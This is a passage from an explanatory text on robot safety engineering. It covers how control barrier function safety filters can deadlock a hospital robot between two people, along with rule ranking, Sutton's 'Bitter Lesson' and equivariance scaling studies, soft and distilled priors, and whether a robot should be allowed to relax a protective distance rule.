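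1. The engineers choose a function h that is positive where the robot may be, zero on the edge of that region and negative outside it. For the person at (3, 0.9), they can use h₁ = (x − 3)² + (y − 0.9)² − 1. The safe set consists of all points where h₁ ≥ 0.
2. They limit how fast h may fall, by requiring dh/dt ≥ −a · h for some positive number a. The nearer the robot is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach, and on the edge itself h may not fall at all.
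3. At every moment, the filter takes the velocity that the robot's ordinary controller asks for and replaces it with the nearest velocity that meets this condition. If the wanted velocity already meets it, the filter changes nothing.

A function h is a control barrier function if, at every safe point, the robot has at least one action that meets the condition. As long as the robot's actions meet the condition, h never drops below its starting value times e^(−at), so a robot that starts in the safe set stays there.

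Let the wanted velocity be (−0.1x, −0.1y), which points straight at the goal and has a speed of 0.8 metres per second at the start. At the point (4, 0.25), h₁ is 0.42, so with a = 1 it may fall by at most 0.42 per second. The wanted velocity there, (−0.4, −0.025), would make h₁ fall by 0.77 per second. The nearest permitted velocity is about (−0.28, −0.10), so the robot slows down and veers away from the person.

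The value of a determines how early the filter intervenes. If only the person at (3, 0.9) is present, the filter first changes the robot's course about 2.5 metres from them with a = 0.5, 1.4 metres with a = 1, and 1.1 metres with a = 5. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) describes high values as less restrictive but more short-sighted.

### Why the robot stops

Call the wanted velocity u₀ and the filtered one u. The gradient ∇h₁ is an arrow that points directly away from the first person, and ∇h₂ points away from the second. Finding the nearest permitted velocity is a standard optimisation problem, and its solution always has the form

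u = u₀ + λ₁∇h₁ + λ₂∇h₂.

The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ are never negative, and each is zero unless its limit is active, meaning that it is holding the robot back. An active limit therefore adds a push away from the person, just strong enough to meet the condition. The robot stops short of its goal when the pushes cancel the wanted velocity:

u₀ + λ₁∇h₁ + λ₂∇h₂ = 0.

When the robot has stopped, h no longer changes, so dh/dt is zero. An active limit means that dh/dt equals −a · h, so h must also be zero, and the robot is exactly on the edge. This result does not depend on the value of a, so the engineers cannot remove the stop by changing a. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove this for a broad class of systems in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*. They also show that choosing another function h for the same safe set makes no difference.

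With only the first person present, the robot stops only if a single gradient cancels the wanted velocity. This can happen only where the robot, the person and the goal are in line, at about (3.96, 1.19). A robot that approaches exactly along this line will stop there, but the smallest deviation makes it slide off to one side. A robot that starts from (8, 0.5) never comes near that point.

With both people present, their circles overlap and form a notch at (3.44, 0). The wanted velocity there is (−0.344, 0), and the gradients are (0.87, −1.8) and (0.87, 1.8). If λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.197, the sideways parts of the two pushes cancel, and the backward parts add up to 0.344, which cancels the wanted velocity.

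Small pushes don't free the robot. Both limits are active near the notch, so with a = 1, h₁ and h₂ each shrink by a factor of e every second. The only nearby point where both are zero is the notch. If someone pushes the robot back 10 centimetres, it returns to within about half a centimetre of the notch in three seconds.

The trap also catches robots from a wide area. A robot that starts at (8, y) ends up in the notch whenever y is between −2.4 and 2.4, because the filtered robot can never move away from its goal. Standing still is always permitted here, and it is always closer to the wanted velocity than any movement away from the goal. But to get round the pair from the notch, the robot would first have to increase its distance from the goal from 3.44 to at least 4.13 metres.

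The number of failed deliveries is 0 with nobody there, 0 with either person alone and 1 with both. The interaction measure from the previous section is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the failure is due entirely to the combination.

### When an unwanted stop is stable

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) showed in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* that a single round obstacle can trap a robot. They studied a related controller that replaces the separate wanted velocity with a function V, which is lowest at the goal. The controller looks for the smallest velocity that lowers V at a required rate. It may miss this rate at a penalty, which makes the goal a soft constraint, but it must always respect the safety limit, which is a hard constraint.

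In their example, V = 3x² + y²/2, so a sideways departure from the goal counts six times as much as a forward one. The obstacle is a circle of radius 1.5 around (0, 3). Suppose the robot reaches the top of the circle, at (0, 4.5), from above. V is 10.13 there and would rise to 10.26 if the robot moved 30 centimetres along the edge, so it stays where it is. If both directions counted equally, with V = x²/2 + y²/2, the same movement would lower V from 10.13 to 10.04, and the robot would slide round the obstacle.

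Reis and colleagues' theorem compares how sharply V curves at the stop with how sharply the edge curves there. In this example, the stop is stable if the sideways weight is more than three times the forward weight. Robots that start far from the obstacle can also get trapped. A simulated robot that started at (4, 4) never reached the goal.

*On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) identified all possible resting points of this kind of controller and proposed a modified version. But Mestres, Mousavi and Ames note that this approach is proven to reach the goal only from starting points near it.

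*A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar, 2025) proves a result for several simultaneous limits that covers the two-person example. If the robot stops where as many edges meet as there are dimensions, and the edges' gradients point in independent directions, the stop must be stable. The hospital floor has two dimensions and two edges meet in the notch, so no choice of cost function or speed could make this stop unstable.

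In three dimensions, two edges meet along a curve, and a flying robot might escape by sliding along it, again depending on the curvature. Reis and colleagues simulated a system whose controller had to avoid two overlapping ellipsoids, and the system came to rest at the top of the ring where their surfaces met.

Mestres, Chen and colleagues found a rule for counting the stops on a flat floor. Suppose there is one connected obstacle of limited size with a smooth edge, and every stop is either stable or a saddle, which means that the robot drifts away from it after almost any small push. The number of stops is then always odd, with one more saddle than stable stops. A single person produces one saddle. The two overlapping circles produce three stops, a saddle behind each person and the stable one in the notch. (The notch is a corner, but rounding it off slightly would not change the count.)

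There must therefore be at least one point where the robot stops, unless it circles or runs away. Some robots will pass the obstacle on the left and others on the right, and a robot on the dividing line can do neither. A lone saddle is harmless in practice because almost no robot starts exactly on that line.

If the robot is inside a closed room without obstacles, the number of stops is even, and it is zero if the ordinary controller would never leave the room. But a controller that takes a roundabout route can get stuck even in a round room. In one example, the wall is the circle of radius √10 around (0, 2), and the goal is at (0, 0). At the point (3, 3) on the wall, the controller commands the velocity (9, 3), which points straight out of the room. The filter cancels this velocity completely, so the robot stays at the wall although nothing stands between it and the goal.

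### Circling and running away

A filtered system can also fail by entering a limit cycle, a closed path that it repeats forever. Mestres, Chen and colleagues prove that, on a flat floor with finitely many separate obstacles, engineers can rule out limit cycles by setting the parameter *a* high enough. Every path that stays within a bounded area then ends at the goal or at one of the unwanted stops.

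This remedy can fail in three dimensions. In the team's example, a ball of radius 1 metre is centred 2 metres from the goal, and the system would normally spiral in towards the goal. With the filter on, the system can circle indefinitely on the far side of the ball, at a radius of 0.92 metres, completing a turn every 6.3 seconds. This path exists for every value of a because it lies entirely on the ball's surface.

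A filter can also keep its own limit while something else grows without bound. Suppose a robot balances on two wheels and has to drive forwards to catch itself when it tips forwards. In a simplified model, its tilt in degrees, θ, and its speed in metres per second, s, follow

dθ/dt = θ − 5s.

A filter caps the robot's speed at 1 metre per second. At this speed, the robot can hold a tilt of exactly 5 degrees. But if it tips to 6 degrees, the extra degree grows by a factor of e every second and reaches 20 degrees after three seconds. The robot falls over without breaking the speed limit. Without the filter, it could have caught itself by driving faster. Choi and colleagues therefore warn that engineers have to check the stability of every part of the robot's motion that the limit does not constrain.

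The 2026 results of Mestres, Mousavi and Ames allow such cases to be checked in advance when the system is linear and has a single limit with a flat edge. In a linear system, every rate of change is a weighted sum of the quantities that describe the system. Its eigenvalues give the rates at which particular combinations of these quantities grow or shrink. A positive real eigenvalue means exponential growth, and a negative one means decay. While the filter is active, the balancing robot has the eigenvalues −a, for its speed, and +1, for its tilt.

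The team proved three results:

- If none of the eigenvalues with the filter active is zero, the goal is the only resting point exactly when the number of positive real ones is even. The balancing robot has one, so it must have another resting point, which is the tilt of 5 degrees at full speed.
- If any of these eigenvalues is real and positive, some paths run off without bound. For a system with one control input, such as this robot, no choice of linear controller or of a can prevent this.
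- The system reaches its goal from every starting point if it would settle both with the filter always active and with it always off, and if the product of the two matrices that describe these cases has no negative real eigenvalue.

The condition on the product is needed because a system that settles in each mode can still fail to settle when it switches between them.

Engineers can use the last result to design the ordinary controller so that it works with the filter. In a simulation of a mid-sized aircraft, the team limited the roll rate to 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) per second and chose a controller that met the conditions.

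These guarantees don't apply to the two people in the corridor, because there are two limits and both are round. The team leaves multiple limits and nonlinear systems to future work. Mestres, Chen and colleagues had already shown that a linear system with one control input has exactly one unwanted stop when the obstacle is a circle on a flat floor, and that this stop is always a saddle. Their result also covers only one obstacle.

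### Pushing the robot free

If engineers can't rule out a deadlock, they can have the robot detect it and get itself out. *FORMULA* (2026) describes a method for steering teams of robots. The method treats a robot as deadlocked when the safety penalties dominate and the robot hardly moves. It then temporarily shifts the position the robot is steering towards. The filter keeps enforcing the limits throughout.

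In the two-person example, a push has to be long because the shortest way out of the notch follows the edge of one circle for 1.4 metres, and the robot slides back if the push ends sooner. With the filter still on, a push directly sideways at 0.5 metres per second takes about 3.5 seconds to get the robot out. Random pushes that change direction every second will mostly cancel out. A push that always goes left works better here but fails if there is a wall on the left. Pushes also make the robot move less predictably right where people are standing.

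The engineers could instead remove the notch by treating the two people as one obstacle. A circle of radius 1.9 around (3, 0) covers both exclusion circles. It has only a saddle, at (4.9, 0), so the robot from (8, 0.5) slides around the circle and reaches its goal. But this blocks 11.3 square metres of floor instead of 6.2. The robot could no longer deliver to a table at (4.5, 0), although the table is more than 1.7 metres from both people.

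Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada proposed a different fix for their controller. When the robot approaches an obstacle, the controller rotates the cost V around the goal so that the slope of V never lines up with the direction away from the obstacle. They proved that this leaves no points on the obstacle's edge where the robot can stop, and in simulations the robot reached the goal from all the starting points they had used before. But their proof assumes a single convex obstacle, one without notches. The two overlapping circles are not convex, and such shapes are common in a crowd.

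### Planning ahead

The filter gets stuck because it checks only the present moment. A planner that compares whole routes would find an 8.8-metre route round the outside of the upper circle, only about 80 centimetres longer than the straight line. LeCun's proposed system would also apply its guardrails to whole plans.

*Exact Signed-Distance Control Barrier Functions via Minkowski Operations for Safe Navigation* (2026) calls deadlocks "inevitable" for its own combination of a goal-seeking controller and a filter, because the method is local. It recommends using the filter alongside a planner, not in place of one. The paper also found that describing the shapes of robot and obstacles exactly, instead of simplifying them, creates new kinds of deadlock, so a more accurate model can make a robot get stuck more often. One kind arises because a wheeled robot cannot move sideways, so it may need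 to turn to get past a corner but have no room to do so.

Planning requires more information and computation than filtering. The filter uses only people's current positions, while the planner also has to predict where they will be when the robot reaches them. If the person at (3, 0.9) starts walking upwards at 1.4 metres per second, they will block the planned route within a second. The robot must then plan again, and in a dense crowd it may find no route. A filter kept as a backup can still stop the robot in a notch that the planner did not predict.

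Improving the ordinary controller without adding a planner may not be enough to avoid the problem. For one system with a single control input, Mestres, Chen and colleagues constructed an obstacle that creates a stable unwanted stop under every linear controller that would otherwise reach the goal. A nonlinear controller might still avoid this stop, and a planner that chooses between left and right is nonlinear.

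### Conflicts between driving functions

Cars contain many functions that engineers develop and test separately. Software engineers call it a feature interaction when one function changes the effect of another. A feature interaction can cause a failure even when each function works correctly by itself.

For example, suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead. The emergency brake commands a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, which would stop the car in 8.3 metres. The cruise control reacts only to other cars, detects none ahead and commands an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared. If the software averages the two commands, the car decelerates at only 2.5 metres per second squared. It would need 20 metres to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at 6.3 metres per second. Both functions work as their engineers intended, but averaging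 their commands causes the collision.

Limits can also leave a car with no permitted action. Suppose one function keeps it at least 10 metres behind the car in front, and another keeps it at least 10 metres ahead of the car behind. Both gaps are exactly 10 metres, with the car in front travelling at 18 metres per second and the car behind at 20. The first function requires a speed of at most 18 and the second a speed of at least 20, so the car can satisfy either one alone but not both.

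A filter with two such limits has no output that satisfies both. Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar show that this can't happen if the system stays put unless it is driven and the limits don't move. The hospital robot among people standing still meets both conditions, so it may get stuck, but it can always stand still safely. A car in moving traffic may not be able to stop safely.

Several vehicles can also block one another. *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) defines a deadlock between robots as a state in which all of them are at rest, the filtered commands are all zero, and none has cleared the area where they might collide. The traffic rule of giving way to vehicles from the right can produce such a state. If three cars reach a crossroads together, one has nobody on its right and goes first. If four arrive together, each has a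 car on its right, so all four wait. Human drivers solve this by waving somebody through, but four driverless cars that follow only this rule would stay stopped until something else intervened.

### Ranking the rules

The engineers could decide in advance which rule takes priority. If the emergency brake takes priority over the cruise control, the car stops in time. If the gap in front takes priority over the gap behind, the car slows to 18 metres per second, even though the gap behind it will shrink.

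The hospital robot's filter already ranks safety above the goal, so the robot waits in the notch instead of pushing through. Ranking one of the two safety limits above the other would free the robot, but it would give one person less protection than the other, and the engineers have no good reason to favour either person.

They can instead rank different distances. Suppose the robot must never come within 0.85 metres of anyone, should arrive within a few minutes if it can, and should keep a full metre away when this doesn't prevent it from arriving. After waiting for a minute in the notch, it shrinks both circles to a radius of 0.85 metres. The people stand 1.8 metres apart, so the circles no longer overlap, and the robot passes midway between the people, 0.9 metres from each.

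This gives up the guarantee of a full metre. People who often stand in the robot's way will also experience the exception more often. Whether 10 centimetres matter depends on why the engineers chose a metre. If they added a margin for errors in the person detector, the robot now uses up part of that margin whenever it is in a hurry.

A strict ranking also does not account for how much is at stake. If two people stand 1.6 metres apart in a narrow corridor, the robot cannot pass between them without coming within 0.85 metres of at least one, so it will wait behind them even if it is carrying a defibrillator. The engineers could add an exception for emergencies, but they would have to think of it beforehand. They would also have to give every new rule a place in the order, and five rules can be ranked in 120 ways.

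Weighting the rules avoids this rigidity, because a large benefit under one rule can then outweigh a small drawback under another. But it can also bring back the deadlock, as in Isaac Asimov's short story "Runaround" (1942). His robots must not harm humans, must obey orders unless this would harm a human, and must protect themselves unless this conflicts with the other two rules. As written, the rules always rank obedience above self-protection, but in the robot's brain they act like forces of varying strength.

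In the story, two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool. They give the order casually, so its force is weak, and the manufacturer has strengthened Speedy's self-protection because he was expensive. The danger to him grows as he nears the pool. At a certain distance the order and the self-protection rule balance, and Speedy circles the pool there for hours. Increasing the danger only makes him circle further out. One of the men finally frees him by walking into the deadly sunlight, which brings in the rule about harm to humans. That rule overrides the other two.

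## Assumptions that can be weakened, learned or removed

Without its belief about gravity, the robot on the space station would not have let go of 99 cups before changing its behaviour, and without its distance rule it would not have got stuck in front of two people when it had plenty of room to drive round them. Perhaps engineers can prevent inflexible behaviour by building in less and letting the system learn more. The computer scientist Richard Sutton gave the best-known argument for this in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson".

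### Sutton's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. The computing power available to researchers keeps growing.
2. General methods, which assume little about their subject, keep improving as computing power grows.
3. The world is too complex for the simple descriptions of it that people build into machines.
4. With enough computing power, a general method can find the world's structure by itself.

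Sutton concludes that designers should build in only the methods a system uses to discover such structure. *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child* (Luo, Li and Deng, 2025) quotes his list of what to leave out: "simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries". The hospital robot has built-in assumptions about all four.

The first premise is plausible, but more computing power does not give the robot more experience of a particular hospital. The robot meets 300 people a day however fast its processor is. A simulator can supply more experience, but somebody has to write it, and its three dimensions and gravity are then assumptions built into the simulator instead of the robot.

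The third premise is doubtful for physics. It takes only three numbers to specify the direction and strength of gravity. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) describes a reply known as the "Bittersweet Lesson", which holds that symmetries and conservation laws are truths about the world and not just useful rules of thumb. But an engineer can still apply a true law to the wrong system. Energy conservation holds for isolated systems, for example, but a real pendulum loses energy to friction.

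### The case for core knowledge

Developmental psychologists such as Elizabeth Spelke have found that very young children have a basic grasp of objects, actions, number, space and social relations. These psychologists call this core knowledge. Brenden Lake and colleagues compared it to start-up software, because children use it to learn other things.

Children learn simple skills first and build complex ones on top of them. Luo and colleagues argue that language models lack this foundation, so a model may do well on a hard problem and fail when somebody changes a detail. They also argue, citing the psychologist Gary Marcus among others, that as long as nobody can explain why making models larger has worked, its past success is a poor reason to expect it to remove every remaining weakness.

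Their evidence includes tests of twelve abilities in models that process both pictures and text. GPT-4o came close to human performance at understanding people's intentions, which children can't do until at least six or seven. But it failed badly at working out how a scene looks from somebody else's position, which some children can do at three. Larger models were no better at this than smaller ones.

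A supporter of Sutton can reply that GPT-4o is long out of date, and that a flat trend across the models tested may not continue. The findings about children are also inconclusive, because some researchers think children learn core knowledge very early instead of being born with it. For an engineer, whether this knowledge is innate or learned early matters less than whether it is present before other learning starts.

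The two sides are also closer than they seem. Luo and colleagues think today's architectures could acquire core knowledge, and propose teaching it with large amounts of synthetic training data. This leaves the architecture general, as Sutton wants, but the designers still choose what the system learns first, so this knowledge is still a built-in assumption, stored in the weights instead of the architecture.

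### Symmetry in larger networks

Rotational symmetry is convenient for testing Sutton's last premise, because researchers can build it into one network, leave it out of another and give both more and more computing power. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) did this with a standard transformer and an equivariant version of it. Each network received the positions of simulated falling and colliding objects at two moments and had to predict their positions at a third. The input included the direction of gravity, so the symmetry was exact.

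The team varied the training budget from 10^16 to 10^19 arithmetic operations. At every budget, the equivariant network's loss was about half that of the ordinary one. If C is the number of operations, the best loss each can reach is roughly

L_ordinary = 1.03 / C^0.268 and L_equivariant = 0.14 / C^0.236.

The ratio of the two losses is 7.4 / C^0.032, which falls from 2.3 at the smallest budget to 1.8 at the largest. If this trend continued, the ordinary network would catch up at about 10^27 operations, some 100 times the budget of the largest language models of 2024. But this extrapolation covers eight powers of ten, and the exponents are uncertain enough that the gap might never close.

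By the same formulas, the ordinary network needs about nine times as many operations to match the equivariant one at the largest budget. This advantage could vanish in practice. Brehmer and colleagues report that two networks with the same nominal number of operations could differ tenfold in training time, partly because their equivariant program used the hardware inefficiently.

The equivariant network also needed fewer examples, but the ordinary one caught up when the team trained it for thousands of passes on randomly rotated and shifted copies of the examples. The designers of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins, chose this approach. Brehmer and colleagues report that the designers found no benefit in equivariant networks.

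Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, came to a conclusion more favourable to built-in symmetry. A force field predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one. They trained four types of network on up to 34 million examples and found that the loss was roughly proportional to 1/C^γ, with a different exponent γ for each type. To halve the loss, one has to multiply the computation by 2^(1/γ):

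| Network | γ | Extra computation to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|
| No built-in rotational symmetry | 0.14 | 132 times |
| Equivariant, using simple arrows | 0.17 | 55 times |
| Using distances and angles | 0.26 | 15 times |
| Equivariant, using more detailed geometric quantities | 0.40 | 5.6 times |

With these exponents, the advantage of the symmetric networks grows with the budget, the opposite of what Sutton would predict. But symmetry may not explain the whole difference. The last type improved faster still when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh let it use even more detailed quantities, although its symmetry was exact in both cases. They also chose a simple network for the first row because ordinary transformers became unstable in their experiments.

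A newer network without rotational symmetry did much better. Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, built this network from transformers and gave it 730 million weights. It scored 0.924 out of 1 on a benchmark for identifying stable materials. The best equivariant network, which was the same type as the one in the last row of the table, scored 0.925. On a set of molecules divided into seven groups, a smaller version of the transformer network predicted energies more accurately than that equivariant type in all seven groups and forces more accurately in five. It needed three times as many passes through the data, but each pass took less computation, so the team estimates that the total was about the same.

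Ordinary networks can thus match symmetric ones on a task where the symmetry is exact, at least when the training set is large. This supports Sutton's fourth premise for rotations, but it gives engineers with little data no reason to remove a true symmetry. Creed and colleagues report that a carefully chosen set of 400,000 structures gave results at least as good as those from a set 250 times larger, so the choice of data matters as well as the amount. They consider it an open question whether built-in physics still helps at extreme scale.

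### Which symmetries a network can learn

Even Bigi and colleagues' network has some built-in symmetries. It treats a molecule the same regardless of its position or the order of its atoms in the input. The researchers explain this choice by estimating how many transformed copies of an example a network would need in order to learn each symmetry from data.

Suppose a molecule's energy changes noticeably when an atom moves by 0.1 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and depends on atoms up to 4 ångströms from a central atom. Rotations can move the farthest of these anywhere on a sphere of radius 4 ångströms, so covering the sphere in steps of 0.1 ångströms takes about 4π × 4² / 0.1², or 20,000, rotated copies of each training example. This is feasible, especially since a large dataset already contains similar groups of atoms in many orientations. Learning a reflection through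 a point takes only two copies. But 30 neighbouring atoms can be listed in 30! orders, or about 2.7 × 10^32, which no dataset could cover.

The same calculation applies to the hospital robot. If it has to place objects up to 4 metres away to within 10 centimetres, it needs about 2π × 4/0.1, or 250, copies of the scene turned about the vertical axis, so it could learn this symmetry. But it could not learn from copies alone that the order in which its software lists 30 people makes no difference, so the engineers should build that in. This assumption is also safe, because the order of the list has no effect on the people.

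Most of these experiments measure efficiency, but one from Bigi and colleagues concerns rigidity. A program searched for a stable arrangement of titanium atoms, starting from an unstable cubic one, like a pencil balanced on its tip. With an equivariant network, the forces on the atoms cancelled exactly, so the search ended where it began. A network without built-in symmetry made small errors that pushed the atoms off balance, and they slid into a more stable arrangement, though not the most stable one.

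The equivariant network's prediction was correct here, since the forces do cancel. The search got stuck because it needed a nudge, which engineers could also supply on purpose. Accidental nudges may also distort stable materials. When the team used its network to relax 256,963 materials, only 70 per cent kept their original symmetry by a strict test, and 88 per cent by a looser one. Some of the others may have been unstable, but the network's errors had probably distorted many stable ones.

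### A constrained path beside a free one

An engineer who is unsure about a symmetry does not have to choose between building it in and leaving it out. Finzi, Benton and Wilson, in *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints*, give each layer of a network two paths. One path, with weights A, must obey the symmetry. The other, with weights B, is free. The layer adds their outputs, so its total weights are W = A + B, and training adds a penalty to the loss:

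|A|² / (2σ_A²) + |B|² / (2σ_B²).

The squared length |A|² is the sum of the squares of the weights in A. The constants σ_A² and σ_B² determine how strong the penalty on weights is for each path. In their experiments on moving objects, Finzi and colleagues set σ_A² to 100,000 and σ_B² to 1, so the penalty for large weights is very small on the symmetric path and much larger on the free one.

Suppose the robot's steering depends on two weights, one for people on its left and one for people on its right. Mirror symmetry requires the two to be equal. If the best weights are (3, 3), the symmetric path can supply them alone, at a penalty of 18/200,000, or 0.00009. If people in this hospital keep to the right, the best weights might be (3, 1). The symmetric path can supply (2, 2), but only the free path can supply the remaining (1, −1), which adds a penalty of (1² + 1²)/2 = 1. If unequal weights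 lower the loss by 0.01 for every recorded encounter, the total reduction outweighs the penalty after about 100 encounters.

Finzi and colleagues tested this on two simulated mechanical systems, one of them a double pendulum. When the symmetry was exact, their network did nearly as well as a strictly symmetric one. When they added wind to the pendulum, which made the symmetry approximate, their network did better than both the strictly symmetric network and one with no built-in symmetry. When they deliberately built in the wrong symmetry, their network did about as well as the one with no built-in symmetry, while the strictly symmetric one failed.

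They then applied the same idea to the convolutional network's assumptions about nearness and position. These suit photographs, but not tables of measurements that somebody has arranged as if they were images. The numbers below are errors on new data, in per cent for photographs and as mean squared errors for the tables:

| Data | Free network | Both paths | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
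| Photographs | 37.6 | 12.6 | 12.0 |
| Energy | 0.39 | 0.73 | 1.34 |
| Fertility | 0.049 | 0.060 | 0.076 |
| Pendulum | 4.65 | 4.25 | 4.63 |
| Wine | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.79 |

On photographs, the network with both paths got nearly all the benefit of the hard assumption. On three of the four tables it did slightly worse than the free network, and on the energy data its average error was almost twice as large, although the results varied so much between runs that this could be chance. A soft assumption still does harm when it is false, as in the calculation about trolleys.

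The results for simulated robots were less consistent. After 100 predicted steps, using two paths reduced the average error from 9.8 to 7.0 per cent for a one-legged hopper, but increased it from 16 to 20 per cent for a four-legged "ant". In reinforcement learning, the two paths helped on most robots but made learning unstable on a humanoid. Finzi and colleagues suspect that some of their layers amplify badly scaled inputs. An engineer also has to specify how every input behaves under the symmetry, for example which numbers are joint angles and which are velocities, and mistakes are easy to make.

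Some ways of softening a symmetry may bring no gain. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained their ordinary network with an additional loss for wrong answers on five randomly rotated copies of each example. The exponent stayed at 0.14, but each example took six times as much computation. At a fixed compute budget, this would raise the loss by about 29 per cent (a factor of 6^0.14). Training with a second kind of symmetry loss was unstable. They did not test residual pathways, which keep a symmetric path in the architecture and so might scale better.

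### Distilling an assumption into starting weights

Residual pathways work for assumptions that an engineer can express as a restriction on the weights. "Short rules are more likely than long ones" is hard to express in this way, but it is easy to write a program that generates examples of it. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, use such programs to put a chosen prior into a network's starting weights. They call the method inductive bias distillation, and it has three steps:

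1. The researchers write the prior as a program that generates learning tasks, with more probable tasks appearing more often.
2. They draw many tasks from it.
3. For each task, they copy the network, train the copy on a few examples and test it on others. They then adjust the original's starting weights so that the next copy would learn this task better.

The third step is a form of meta-learning. The tasks were artificial languages, such as the one consisting of AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. The prior favoured languages with short definitions.

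The method worked very well when the prior suited the task. On 56 artificial languages that the network had not seen, it learned from nearly as few examples as a program that applied Bayes' rule to explicit definitions. A network with the same architecture and ordinary starting weights needed about ten times as many examples. The Bayesian program took between a minute and seven days per language, while the network took at most two and a half minutes.

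English fits the prior only roughly. The artificial languages had at most ten symbols, while the 8.5 million words of parents' speech that McCoy and Griffiths used contain about 17,000 different words. They measured perplexity, which is 20 if a model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. The distilled prior lowered perplexity only slightly, from 19.75 to 19.67. With a small network and one thirty-second of the text, the drop was larger, from 57.4 to 51.2. The prior never made the results much worse. It helped with sentences that repeat a structure, such as "the book on the chair in the room is blue", but the ordinary network did better on some other points of grammar.

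Nothing penalises a network for moving away from its starting weights, so enough contrary data can overwrite a false prior, though this can take a while. McCoy and Griffiths suspect that their network needed a certain amount of English before it could adjust to the language, and that larger networks need more because they have more weights to change. The same process can erase a true assumption, for instance if the robot spends months in a storeroom full of balloons.

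An engineer could use distillation to give the robot a belief about gravity that it can revise. If one simulated room in a thousand is weightless, the robot can learn to expect objects to fall, but to revise that expectation after seeing a few cups float. If every simulated room has normal gravity, nothing in its training rewards such a revision. Experiments by Bencomo and colleagues suggest that a robot trained this way would do badly in orbit, because their networks with meta-learned weights failed on problems far from those in the earlier training.

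### When learned assumptions are rigid

A general method replaces engineers' assumptions with learned ones, which can be just as inflexible. Suppose the robot's vision network learned from photographs in which one trolley in 100,000 had lost one of its four wheels. The robot then sees a trolley with three wheels, and the picture is 95 times as likely if a wheel is missing as if all four are there. Because missing wheels were so rare in the photographs, the odds of one are still only 95 to 99,999, and the network reports four wheels with 99.9 per cent confidence.

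On the wards, it makes sense for the robot to report four wheels even when one seems to be missing, because nearly every apparent gap is a shadow or a wheel hidden behind another. In the repair workshop, where half the trolleys have lost a wheel, the correct odds given an apparent gap would be 95 to 1 in favour of three wheels. The robot will still report four, push the trolleys and tip them over. If its weights no longer change after training, no number of failures will change its behaviour, so the soft assumption has become a hard one.

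Looking at the trolley again may not help. If the network misjudges it because of what it has learned about trolleys in general, it will make much the same mistake from every angle. Three views would be enough if they were independent, since 95³ is about 857,000, which exceeds the odds against a missing wheel. A separate program that counts round objects without recognising trolleys would be more useful.

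Larger networks and more training data do not reliably make a learned symmetry carry over fully to new images. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) found that a network's size, data or training method can matter more than its architecture for how well it learns a symmetry. But every type of network tested followed the symmetry less closely on new images than on its training images, so part of what it had learned applied only to those.

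Further training can make learned assumptions flexible again. Bigi and colleagues trained a network on a large set of materials, then retrained it on a smaller, more varied set. The retraining took fewer than a twentieth of the passes that a new network needed, and the error was half that of a network trained on the smaller set alone. What a network has already learned can therefore help it adapt faster, but somebody has to notice the problem and supply the data, for example by telling the robot in the workshop that the trolleys it reports as complete are missing a wheel. A wrong assumption is easier to find if an engineer wrote it down, as the yellow vests example showed.

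### Should a robot be able to revise a protective rule?

A robot can test its assumption about gravity at the risk of breaking a few cups, but testing its distance rule could injure people. Suppose the engineers let the robot drop the rule after 5,000 close passes without an injury. They don't know that many patients in this hospital are frail and that one close pass in 10,000 injures somebody. The chance of 5,000 harmless passes is (1 − 1/10,000)^5,000, or 61 per cent. If 100 such hospitals each used one of these robots, about 61 of the robots would drop the rule. At 300 close passes a day, each of those 61 would then injure someone about once a month.

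The engineers could demand more evidence, such as 30,000 harmless passes, which would reduce the chance of wrongly dropping the rule to 5 per cent. But 95 of every 100 robots would injure somebody, and only then learn that the rule is needed. Sharing records among robots would make the test faster but no safer.

The robot's evidence may also be biased. If a patient stumbles after the robot has gone round the corner, the robot will record the pass as harmless. A robot that notices only one injury in five has a 55 per cent chance of recording no injuries in 30,000 passes, compared with 5 per cent if it noticed every injury. Training that rewards fast deliveries does nothing to correct this error, because close passes save time. These are strong arguments for fixed rules, such as LeCun's guardrail objectives.

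However, a fixed rule can also be too permissive. If people with walking frames need a metre and a half, a robot that keeps one metre away will go on frightening or injuring them, however many accidents it records. A distance that was right for a small robot may also be too short for the heavier one that replaces it. If the rule stops too many deliveries, staff may switch the filter off altogether, which is worse than revising the rule carefully.

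One compromise is to let the robot tighten the rule by itself but let only a person relax it. Its mistakes would then cause delays rather than injuries, but they add up. If the robot adds 10 centimetres after every alarm, ten false alarms increase the distance to two metres, and it can no longer pass somebody standing in the middle of a four-metre corridor. Somebody therefore has to review the changes regularly.

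The reviewers need evidence other than injuries. They could count near misses, such as people stumbling or jumping aside. If there are 100 near misses for every injury, an injury rate of one in 10,000 passes implies one near miss in every 100 passes. If 300 supervised passes produce no near miss, the engineers can be 95 per cent sure that the injury rate is below one in 10,000. Even at that rate, the chance that the test injures somebody is only about 3 per cent. However, this method relies on another assumption, that near misses and injuries rise and fall together. It would fail for a patient who is too weak to jump aside and is hurt the first time the robot comes too close.
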